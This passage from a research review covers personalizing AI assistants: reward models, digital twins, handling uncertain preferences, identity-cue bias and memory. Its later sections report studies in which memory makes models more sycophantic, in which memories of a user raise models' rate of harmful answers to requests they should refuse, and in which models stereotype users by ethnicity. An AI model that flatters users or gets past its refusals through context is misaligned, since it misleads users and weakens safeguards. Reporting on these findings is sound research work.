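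| Own and another user's tie, below the shared model | The individual models have mostly learned noise | Keep the shared model |
| All three tie | Users agree, or the method can't detect how they differ | Keep the shared model and test with planted preferences |

Planted preferences should be realistic in size. A developer who cares about two-point gains should plant differences that would produce two-point gains and check that the method finds those differences.

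Comparing a user's own model with the shared model takes many held-out choices. If the two models disagree on 10% of pairs, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes about 7,800 independent pairs. The 9,010 in Community Alignment are about enough. If one user has 225 pairs and a fifth are held out, the remaining test set of 45 is enough to detect only a difference of about 13 points or more. A developer can therefore learn whether personalization helps users on average, but usually not whether it helps a particular user. The average can also hide people like the five reviewers in Zhang and He's study, so the developer should check how widely results vary between users, after allowing for noise.

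The developer should put all the pairs from a conversation into either training or testing, because they share a topic and often a response. Later conversations make a better test than earlier ones, because an assistant has to predict what a user will want next. The developer should also compare the personal model with the shared model separately for each amount of data. P-GenRM was worse than the shared model with two pairs and better with three, and a single average over all users would have hidden that change.

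Finally, the choices in the test have to resemble the decisions the assistant will make. A model that has learned only the user's style could beat both others on her everyday requests. To test whether it has also learned how she weighs her career against her family, the developer would have to score it only on choices where the two conflict, and her record contains just three.

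## Predicting real people's answers from surveys, interviews and writing

The reward models in the last section learned from at most a few hundred choices per person. Other researchers have given a language model much more data about a person: a two-hour interview, hundreds of survey answers or a month of conversation. The resulting model, called a digital twin, is meant to answer as that person would, and the researchers compare its answers with the person's own. These studies show roughly what a person-specific model can do with plentiful evidence, which few assistants will have about a user.

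### What a two-hour interview adds

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used a voice AI to interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

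In a 2026 revision, the team ran the twins on Claude Opus 5.5. The twins never received the survey answers they had to predict, and the team dropped 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview. The table shows how often predictions exactly matched people's answers to the remaining 150. In the last column, 0% is the accuracy of giving everyone the sample's most common answer, and 100% is the accuracy with which people matched their own answers two weeks later.

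| What the prediction used | Correct | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| A paragraph people wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 0.84 | 39% |
| Summary of the interview | 68.7% | 0.86 | 47% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
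| Full interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| People's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

The third column is retest-normalized accuracy, which is a twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. Researchers often use this measure because people don't always repeat their own answers. An earlier version of the study reported normalized scores of 0.83 for twins with interviews, 0.86 for twins with interviews and surveys, and 0.74 for twins with demographics only. In the revised data, giving everybody the same answers scores 0.75, so a score of about three-quarters can be reached without knowing anything about the individual.

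A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them herself. Suppose a question has two options and someone gives her usual answer 88% of the time. Her answers on two occasions will match only 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 88% of the time. So even the best twins may have had more room to improve than the last column suggests.

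The test with shortened interviews is this study's closest measure of how much evidence is enough. The team randomly removed 80% of each transcript, leaving about 1,300 words on average, and the twins kept about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over guessing the most common answer. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, because a random fifth of a long interview probably still touches on childhood, work, religion and politics, whereas the first 24 minutes might cover only childhood. As in the earlier calculation with work messages, a small sample from many parts of a life can be more useful than a large one from a single part.

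The interviews were useful partly because participants answered some survey questions in passing. According to Park and colleagues, participants directly stated the answers to about one in ten GSS questions, and a model could infer the answers to about four in ten from what they said. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, a model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work.

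### A larger test with new questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set digital twins a harder test using Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. In an earlier test on this dataset, twins predicted people's answers with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. That test did not compare the twins with simpler ones that had only demographic data.

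The team invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a particular job. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

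| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers, including those facts | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Nearly 500 further answers raised accuracy by 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They raised the correlation more clearly, but it stayed low. (The model that knew nothing about anyone still has a small positive correlation because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

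The twins also stayed too close to the model's default answers. On average, a full twin's answer differed from the real person's by 25% of the scale, from the answer the model gave without personal data by 18%, and from the demographics-only twin's by 13%. In shrinkage terms, the model gave too little weight to the individual. Using GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or other models didn't solve the problem. The highest correlation the team reached with any setup was 0.23.

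### How the average answer can look accurate

Accuracy measures how close a twin's answers are to people's real answers, while correlation measures how well they track the differences between people, so a twin can do well on one and poorly on the other. Suppose three people answer 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. A twin that answers 4 for all of them has an accuracy of 0.89, although it doesn't distinguish between them. A second twin answers 5, 6 and 7. It matches the differences between the three people exactly, so its correlation is 1, but every answer is two points too high, so its accuracy is only 0.67.

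The mega-study had a similar result for one outcome, how much people felt they lacked control. Using the full data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

A developer could correct the second twin by subtracting two points from every answer, but only after seeing how some real people answered the question. With the best possible correction of this kind, the twin's squared error would be lower than that of guessing the average by a fraction r², where r is the correlation. That is a reduction of 4% at a correlation of 0.20 and 31% at 0.56.

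Researchers can also calculate the correlation across questions for each person, which usually gives a much higher number. Here are two hypothetical people's ratings of three values, and a twin that gives both of them the average of the two:

| | Benevolence | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Second person | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Twin of either | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |

Across the three values, the twin's ratings correlate at 0.98 with each person's own ratings. But the twin rates achievement the same for both people, so its ratings don't show which of them cares more about achievement. The high correlation comes from priorities that the two people share.

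Peng and colleagues note that Park's team calculated correlations across questions, which is one reason its figures were so much higher than theirs. In the revised study, demographics alone gave a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on the Big Five personality traits, yet the average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as guessing the sample mean for everyone. Most of that 0.73 presumably reflects the average person's profile. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations both across each person's answers and across people. The first was higher for every kind of input they tried, including prompts with no personal data.

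An assistant can use the shared part to guess that a new user cares more about benevolence than power, but a population model already gives the same guess. To learn whether the user with the job offer is unusually ambitious, the assistant needs the correlation across people.

### Why twins did better on a German survey

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) found much larger gains than the mega-study on the same two metrics. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a general household survey, and tested them on 183 questions the twins hadn't seen. The table shows one of their setups, which used the model Qwen 3.

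| Answers the twin received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65–0.66 | 0 |
| 38 (demographics) | 0.706 | 0.27 |
| 220 | 0.706 | 0.25 |
| 402 | 0.732 | 0.35 |
| 584 | 0.754 | 0.43 |
| 766 | 0.762 | 0.50 |

The first 182 answers beyond demographics brought no improvement here, and the last 182 added less accuracy than the two batches before them. The best accuracy with any model was 0.788, and the best correlation was 0.59. Choosing the questions that divided people most worked no better than choosing questions at random. Most of the benefit came on questions where the model's default answer was often wrong. Going from demographics to the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions and by 2.2 points on the easiest third, where the twins were already almost 90% accurate.

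Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German survey contains more information about what sets people apart. A less encouraging explanation is that they randomly divided one survey into questions for building the twins and questions for testing them, whereas the mega-study asked its twins about new situations. Neighbouring questions in the German survey could end up in different sets, so an answer about moving to Germany as an adult might help predict one about German classes. Only about 4% of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, while 22% concerned migration and integration and 16% housing and household services.

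Park's twins also had an easier task than the mega-study's, because those with survey data were given the person's other GSS answers when predicting a GSS answer. An assistant predicting how someone will respond to their first offer from abroad has a task more like that of the mega-study's twins.

### Predicting values from statements of values

Attitudes about hiring software or news articles may be harder to predict than values, which are more general. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models predict values, using World Values Survey answers from 93,000 people turned into statements such as "I feel very secure these days". For each of 800 people, a model read up to 200 of the person's statements and then chose which of several others the person would endorse.

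| Basis for the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| Small model trained on other people's answers, 200 statements | 74.7% |

Giving GPT-4o 200 statements about a person raised its accuracy by 8.7 points, and two-thirds of that gain came from the first 50. But GPT-4o started with a poor estimate of what people in general think, and even with all 200 statements it did slightly worse than a population model that used no such statements.

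The last two rows show that the statements contained much more predictive information than GPT-4o extracted. One method, which needs no language model, finds the respondents who share the most statements with the person and predicts the answer that most of them gave. The other is an 8-billion-parameter model that learned from other respondents which answers tend to occur together. Some of their advantage over the worldwide majority answer may come from inferring which country someone lives in, so the majority answer within each country would have been a fairer baseline.

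Park and colleagues have since found the same pattern among Americans, so differences between countries can't explain it. An open-weight language model given a person's interview and survey answers was right 69.0% of the time, and training it on other participants' answers to the same questions raised this to 75.2%. With the same training but only demographics, it reached 62.2%. Decision trees given demographics and survey answers reached 72.6%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 given the interview as well. A developer with limited resources might therefore gain as much from better data on how people's values correlate as from a larger language model.

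Without such data, language models tend to exaggerate how strongly people's answers to different questions correlate. In Park's study, the average absolute correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 among real people, 0.36 among twins with demographics only and 0.21 among twins with interviews and surveys. Attitudes also followed political ideology more closely in the twins (0.57 with demographics only, 0.38 with interviews and surveys) than in real people (0.26). A model with this bias will infer too much from a single statement. If a user says she wants lower taxes, it may wrongly guess her views on religion and family.

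The 200 statements also helped GPT-4o more on some topics than on others. Accuracy rose from 37% to 73% on religious values and from 54% to 72% on social trust, but stayed at 58% on economic values. Knowing that someone prays daily reveals a good deal about her other religious answers but little about her views on income equality.

### From a known profile to a response

Predicting a person's values is a different task from acting on them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used models to write advice for people with known value profiles, and found that giving the model less of the profile helped. They replaced the full profile in the prompt with the person's two most important relevant values and relevant ones the person cared little about. Even without fine-tuning, this raised the correlation between the person's priorities and those in the response from 0.29 to 0.37. On a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite,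 the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.35.

The gains were uneven, and responses were hardest to steer for people who prioritized self-enhancement values such as achievement and power. The paper's explanation is that these values conflict with the cautious, prosocial defaults that models acquire in training. If the user with the job offer puts achievement first, an assistant could know this and still write her a letter that doesn't reflect that priority.

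### Whether people recognize their values in a chatbot's guess

An assistant seldom has a person's questionnaire answers to work from. Yun and colleagues used a language model to infer 20 people's values from a month of chat, then showed each person two unlabelled charts of their values, one from the model and one from their own questionnaire. Fifteen people preferred the questionnaire's chart and five preferred the model's.

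A model also answered questions on participants' behalf about wealth, community and topics they chose, and participants rated each answer from 0% (not like me at all) to 100% (very much like me). Answers based on the chats averaged 77%, those based on the questionnaire 73% and those based on random values 51%. A month of chat was therefore enough to produce answers that people clearly preferred to those based on random values. But the ratings reflected both what an answer said and how it sounded, and the chats gave the model samples of each person's style.

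Recognition is also a weak test because a fluent explanation can be persuasive. The model predicted that the man who rated national security 5 would rate it 2. When he read its reasoning, that he didn't really think about national security, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." Another participant rated caring for nature 6 out of 6, but the model predicted 2, even though he had talked to the bot about meditation, which he connected with nature. Across the group, the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition.

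The questionnaire answers were sometimes inaccurate too. One woman realised that she had misread some of the questions, and another thought that Koreans like herself tend to choose answers in the middle of a scale. Where the two sources disagree, an assistant shouldn't assume that the questionnaire is right. But it also shouldn't assume a low rating for a subject that has never come up, because the best estimate is then close to the population mean.

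### When more text doesn't help

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's ordinary writing is enough for a language model to answer a questionnaire as that person. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, typically about 870 words per person, and had the models complete a Big Five personality questionnaire as each of them.

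A model that describes everyone in the sample as open-minded will usually be nearly right, because most of them scored high on openness (the median was 4.25 on a five-point scale). GPT-4's estimates of openness were off by an average of 0.50 points when it read people's posts and 0.58 when it didn't. Two smaller models that were given no posts were off by 0.47.

The errors varied widely between people. GPT-4, answering one question at a time, was off by about 0.2 points for the quarter of people who scored highest on openness, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. For the lowest quarter, it did worse than drawing a score at random from a large reference sample. In general, the models were more accurate in the middle of a trait's range than at one or both ends. Peng and colleagues likewise found that twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views.

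Some of this error is unavoidable. Shrinking estimates toward the population mean also produces its largest errors for people far from the mean, yet it is still the best strategy when evidence is thin. The fair test is whether personal text reduces the errors for people at the extremes, and in this study it did so only for some models and traits. A population model works worst for these people, so an average over all users can hide a failure to help those who most need a person-specific model.

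Giving GPT-4 longer and longer portions of the six longest texts didn't steadily reduce its error either. The error fell in some cases and stayed level or rose in others. Six texts are too few to show how accuracy depends on length in general, and all four models are now old. But the result is plausible, because another hundred posts about football may contain nothing about how organised someone is.

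Some of the problem came from the models rather than the posts. Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each person's true Big Five scores instead of any writing, and most models' answers still didn't match the scores across their full range. GPT-4's answers matched convincingly for extraversion and neuroticism, and less clearly for the other three traits.

### Which kinds of evidence helped

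A fifth of an interview clearly improved the predictions of Park's twins, though it was not much longer than a typical person's Facebook posts in Di Cursi's study. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed. The interview may have helped more because the interviewer asked about many parts of people's lives, whereas people post about whatever they like.

Evidence also helped more when it was directly related to the question. Zhang and Ma found that answers related to the Big Five predicted a person's personality scores nearly as well as all the available data, while demographics did much worse. In a second dataset, people's memories of the COVID-19 pandemic were the least useful input. Park's interviews were better than survey answers for predicting background, work and religion, but worse for predicting attitudes. Combining the two was about three points more accurate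 than using either alone.

Shortening the evidence did little harm in some studies. In the mega-study, a summary a tenth as long worked about as well as the full record. Kinzinger and Hartmann's summaries did worse than the original answers, especially with two of their three models, because they left out how strongly a statement applied to the person. One woman chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest option, for a question about getting annoyed at interruptions, but her summary said only that she doesn't get annoyed. An assistant's memory that reads "values her career" similarly omits how strongly she values it, which the assistant would need to know to weigh her career against her family.

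All these results concern what people say. Park's economic games, in which participants divided or risked real money, came closer to testing what they do. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices differed from their own choices two weeks later by 0.21 on average. Guessing the sample mean gave an error of 0.28, twins built from demographics gave 0.27, and twins built from interviews and surveys together gave 0.29. People were consistent enough that a model could have beaten the sample mean, but the twins built from a two-hour interview and a long survey did not, and they leaned too far towards the choices that earn the most money.

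Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and the values they express, but not how those values affect their choices when something is at stake. They propose adding records of what people do. If they are right, a long conversation with the user about career and family would tell the assistant more about how she would describe her priorities than about whether she would take the job.

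## What assistants do when evidence about a user is thin

An assistant has to respond to the request it has just received, whereas a researcher building a digital twin can keep interviewing the person until the twin is good enough. When the user asks for a reply to the job offer, the assistant can act on the three career-first episodes, set them aside or ask her what she wants. Several teams have tested which of these three things language models tend to do, mostly with everyday tastes such as food, music and travel.

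### Settled, uncertain and superseded preferences

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues at Meta, 2026) sorts an assistant's evidence about a preference into three states. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, and revised if newer evidence has superseded it. In the paper's example, a user says she likes savoury food, then talks about trying nearby bakeries, and later reveals a new taste for sweet things.

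The team first had annotators read 500 dialogues in five languages and choose the response they would want from an assistant. Three people judged each dialogue.

| What the response does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the stored preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
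| Offers options without committing to one | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Updates to the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People nearly always wanted the assistant to act on an established preference. When the preference was uncertain, they rarely wanted that and instead split almost evenly among three responses, two kinds of question and a choice of options. The team therefore accepted all three for uncertain preferences. It also accepted updating for revised preferences, and accepted only acting on the preference for established ones.

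Language models then wrote conversations for 250 fictional personas, totaling 25,006 turns. Preference changes were planned in advance, so the team knew each persona's correct preferences at every turn. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro and several small open-weight models, took two tests. They chose from four ready-made responses, two of them acceptable, in one test and wrote their own responses in the other.

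| Average over eight models | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked an acceptable response | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Wrote an acceptable response | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Wrote a response that mainly acted on the stored preference | 83% | 59% | 52% |

GPT-5.4 wrote the most acceptable responses, at 62% for uncertain preferences and 68% for revised ones.

Picking is the easier test because a random guess is right half of the time, but guessing doesn't fully explain the gap. If a model guessed whenever it couldn't recognize an acceptable response, a score of 82.4% would mean it recognized one about 65% of the time, still far more often than it wrote one.

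The scoring may make the written responses look worse than users would find them. The team classified each response by its main strategy, but many responses that acted on a stored preference also contained a question or an alternative. A reply that recommends a savoury pie and then asks whether she would like something sweet could count as a failure, although few people would mind it. The same mixture would be more serious in the job-offer case, where she could skim an eager acceptance and miss the question underneath.

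### What prompting and training changed

When Dey and colleagues told the models which strategy to use, the models carried it out in 95% of turns, so the difficulty was in choosing a strategy.

The team tried five ways of helping with that choice without retraining: defining the strategies in the prompt, supplying the user's true preference history, asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving worked examples, and keeping the best of five responses. None helped consistently. Worked examples helped most, raising the share of acceptable responses by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowering it by 3.4 points for established ones. Across these two types of preference, worked examples help overall only if revised preferences come up in more than 42% of turns (3.4/(3.4 + 4.7)). The prompts often just made models more cautious about everything, so the models offered options when people wanted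 them to act.

Supplying the true history had almost no effect, perhaps because the models already had much of the information they needed. In four open-weight models, a simple classifier using their internal activations identified the state of the preference 80.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. It identified the model's upcoming strategy 70% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the two signals were almost unrelated, and strengthening or removing the preference signal barely changed what the models wrote.

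Training worked better. Reinforcement learning that rewarded acceptable strategies, good responses and acceptance by a simulated user raised the four models' average share of acceptable strategies from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for matching the model's internal strategy signal to the choices people had made for that state raised the share to 65.5%. Acceptance by the simulated users rose less, from 43.5% to 48.0%, and remained five points lower for unfamiliar personas than for ones like those in training. So developers can train a model to take doubt into account, but about a third of responses still used an unacceptable strategy after the best training.

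### True facts in the wrong place

An assistant can also misuse a preference it has recorded correctly. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 fictional histories, each with a suitable response and one that has a deliberate error. Three of these errors resemble what could go wrong with the job offer.

- **Irrelevant use.** A user goes to concerts only by original artists and refuses to see tribute acts. Asked to choose a restaurant for an anniversary, the assistant recommends "the original" one and compares the choice to the rule about concerts.
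- **Unsupported inference.** A user once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas. While planning a child's birthday, the user says that budget is not a concern, but the assistant keeps the party cheap because of the trip.
- **A soft preference treated as a rule.** A user with severe social anxiety needs one-to-one sessions and has mentioned that she prefers female practitioners "if possible". When she urgently needs a dermatologist, the assistant puts the practitioner's sex first.

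An assistant that accepts the job because of the three episodes could be making the third mistake. The user may well care about her career, but that doesn't make it the deciding consideration.

Liu's team used these responses to test language models as judges, because developers often rely on such judges to score personalized assistants. The four judges with published results caught 63% to 91% of the unsupported inferences, but only 11% to 43% of the soft preferences treated as rules. On a sample of 100 histories, two human annotators caught 94% of the cases where a response neglected something relevant, but only 56% of the cases where it used something it shouldn't have. Either the second kind of error is easy to miss or people don't always agree that it is an error.

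Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested the underlying decision more directly. They gave a model one preference and one request, and asked it whether to ignore the preference, take it into account or let it determine the answer. For instance, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for something to fall asleep to. The table shows how often people and models were right, grouped by the correct choice.

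| | Ignore it | Take it into account | Let it determine the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models were bad at ignoring irrelevant preferences, even though the prompt reminded them to check whether the preference applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this, but four models are too few to show a trend, and the smallest one did worst.

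Real assistants have to make this decision with thousands of stored details. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built 200 users from more than a million real social-media interactions and used GPT-5.5 to write their personas and conversations. Several tasks test whether an assistant leaves out stored details when it should. For example, when it recommends a hotel, it shouldn't mention that the user once looked into facial surgery.

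Eight combinations of model and memory scored 75% to 87% on leaving irrelevant preferences out of general answers, and 38% to 77% on not bringing up a sensitive event such as a divorce. The effect of memory depended on the model. Replacing the full history with a short written memory lowered GPT-5.5's score on general answers from 85% to 78%, but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 75% to 78%.

PersonaMem-v3 also used a points rule to decide when a user had a preference. An explicit action, such as a like or a comment, earned one point, and an implicit one, such as lingering on a post, earned half a point. A long-term preference required 20 points from explicit evidence (20 likes, for example) or 50 from implicit evidence (100 lingering views). A temporary interest required only three points, so three likes would be enough. PersonaMem-v3 set these thresholds through experiments on its own data,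 and they concern interests rather than values.

### Guesses from identity cues

A model with no memory of a user can still personalize its answers by guessing who she is from how she writes. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 PRISM conversations by 1,396 people and followed each with questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking, such as whether a symptom calls for a doctor. They compared the answers Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) gave to different groups.

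Llama 3 gave Black and White users significantly different answers to just under half of the medical questions. In some of the five subject areas, the models' answers differed between groups on more than half the questions. The models also recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications, and higher ones to women than to men.

The share of questions affected is a poor guide to the size of the effect. With thousands of conversations per question, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and for medicine and law the team picked questions on which the models were unsure. For gender and ethnicity, the average shifts on yes-or-no questions appear to be around 0.1 in log-odds or less. A shift of 0.1 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. The groups may also have talked about different subjects, and the models could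 have been reacting to those.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) had GPT-4o write pairs of dialogues on the same subject that differed only in their cues about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games. Five small models then recommended films after each dialogue. The team tested nine groups, with 50 pairs of dialogues for each. Depending on the model, the cues significantly changed the recommendations for four to seven of the groups. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed them in all five models, while cues associated with White users changed them in none. The White cues may have been less distinctive, or the models' default recommendations may already have resembled those they give White users.

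*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares several kinds of cues to a user's group, from outright statements of identity to hints in the chat history, and finds that more explicit cues produce stronger bias. A test that uses only names or only dialect therefore can't measure how much a model stereotypes people in general.

Instructions are unreliable here too. Yan and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore demographics sometimes increased stereotyping. Removing the internal signal linked to a cue worked as well or better, but removing one attribute's influence often affected another's. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) reduced stereotyping by steering a model's internal representation of the user towards the identity the user had stated.

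Even a correct guess about a user's demographics would do little to help an assistant predict their values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that true demographic facts barely improved the match between a person's priorities and a model's responses.

### Memory, agreement and safety

Assistants with memory also tend to agree with their users more, which is called sycophancy when it makes them less accurate. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception about science or medicine, or a norm that would justify an immoral act. A model later answered a question on the same subject. The team measured how often the model gave the answer implied by the user's mistake, counting only questions it had answered correctly without any history. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 with the full conversation and with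 three commercial memory systems.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on the moral questions rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The likely cause is that memory systems compress a conversation into a few short notes, which can keep the user's claim but lose the assistant's objection to it.

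The moral results are harder to interpret than the scientific ones. If an assistant's job is to represent someone's values, following a norm she has stated could be faithful rather than sycophantic. Bensal and colleagues used moral questions on which most people agree, so they had grounds for calling one answer wrong. The model was also relying on a remark from one short conversation, which is little evidence of what a person values.

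*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real histories from 38 US students, who each sent a chatbot about 90 queries over two weeks. It tested how readily five models sided with the user in requests for personal advice. With a memory profile distilled from a student's history, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but didn't change significantly for GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after a synthetic conversation that didn't come from any user, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with personal information.

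The students also rated how far political explanations reflected their own views. Context affected these ratings only when the model had inferred the students' views correctly, in which case ratings rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Students judged Claude Sonnet 4's inferences about their politics at least somewhat accurate in only 45% of cases, and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%.

Harmless memories can also make an assistant less safe. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models requests they should refuse, with and without memories of a fictional user's hobbies, work and routines. GPT-4o gave harmful responses 14.5% of the time without memories and between 24.5% and 29.3% of the time with them, depending on the memory system. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9%.

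The increase came mostly when the memories and the request had similar themes, which suggests that the memories supplied an innocent reason for asking. But a hobby or a money problem is weak evidence of why someone asks a particular question. Guo and colleagues reduced the harm by having the model check whether memories had made a request look more legitimate than it was.

### What staying with the default costs

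An assistant that ignored what it knows about people would avoid all these errors but make different ones. In one of Liu's examples, a user has said repeatedly that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy. When she asks whether her daughter could use a gym's nutrition station, the assistant calls it a solid option for kids.

When evidence about a user is thin, the population model is usually the safer guess on average, but its mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people. If nine users in ten want one kind of reply and the tenth always wants another, defaulting to the majority's preference is wrong 10% of the time overall but every time for the tenth user. A personalized assistant that was wrong 12% of the time for everyone would have a worse average, but it would cut the tenth user's error rate from 100% to 12%. The benchmarks above mostly report averages, so they don't measure how much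 people with uncommon preferences lose under the default.

Switching to a default for the user's group may not help much. If an assistant recommends films to someone because of her presumed ethnicity, its choices are still not based on her own tastes.

Automated judging could make the problem worse. In Liu's tests, the judges classified 26.6% of the responses that neglected a relevant preference as overusing personal information. Training an assistant on these judgments would teach it to neglect those users even more.

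### Asking, hedging and reading the request

Whether to ask depends partly on where the doubt comes from. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?*, propose that assistants separate missing knowledge about a person from real variation in what that person wants, and both from doubt about the situation. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the user wants to negotiate at 60%. There are at least three ways it could have arrived at that number:

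| Where the 60% comes from | What would help |
|---|---|
| 60% of other users negotiate, and it knows nothing about her | A question about how she usually handles offers |
| She negotiated six of her last ten offers, with no visible pattern | A question about this offer, since a general one won't settle it |
| She negotiates when the move suits her partner, and it doesn't know whether this one does | A question about her partner |

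An and colleagues ran no experiment, so the benefit is unproven. They also suggest letting users set a limit on questions, and having an assistant stop asking once the answers no longer reduce its uncertainty.

Dey's survey suggests why users might welcome a budget. When a preference was settled, participants chose a response that asked about it only 4.4% of the time. An assistant that asked anyway would waste the user's attention and might seem not to have listened. Asking about the job offer is still worthwhile, because a mistake would be far worse for her than being asked.

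The assistant could also hedge by preparing two drafts, one that accepts and one that negotiates. When preferences were uncertain, people in Dey's study liked a choice of options about as much as being asked a question. But options take time to read, and two ten-page relocation plans are harder to compare than two short emails. Feng's team also counts it as an error if an assistant gives both general and personalized suggestions when the user wanted only one kind.

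Sometimes an assistant can infer what a user means from the wording of a request, without asking a question. The method developed by Feng and colleagues lists the things a user might mean and predicts how she would have phrased a request for each. It then compares those phrasings with what she actually wrote and considers how plausible each meaning is given her stored preferences. If she asks for music to sleep to, the method sets aside her stored preference for a strong rhythm, because someone who wanted that would probably not have asked for something to sleep to.

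When memory held several preferences, the method raised the share of cases in which a model handled all of them correctly from 1.3% to 24.0%. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, it raised the share from 48% to 73%, while a simple reminder to check relevance lowered it to 13%. Because the commercial cases were all failures, they can't show whether the method would make good responses worse.

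### Starting from the population and adapting

Another remedy is to start with a population model and adjust it using feedback, much as shrinkage does. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, built an assistant that offers help without being asked. They first trained it on a simulated week in the lives of 1,000 fictional people to teach it how preferences about timing, autonomy and tone tend to appear. The assistant then adapted to each real user, on their own device, by adjusting the model's internal activations after simple feedback.

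Thirty-four people tried the assistant in scenarios spread over several sessions. They preferred its responses to the unadapted alternatives more often than not, and their satisfaction, trust and comfort increased over time. Familiarity with the assistant could account for some of that increase. The assistant's starting point came from simulated people, who tend to be more alike than real ones, so it may suit unusual users badly. The assistant learned when to interrupt and how briefly to speak, and users reveal those preferences much faster than their values.

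### Letting users correct the profile

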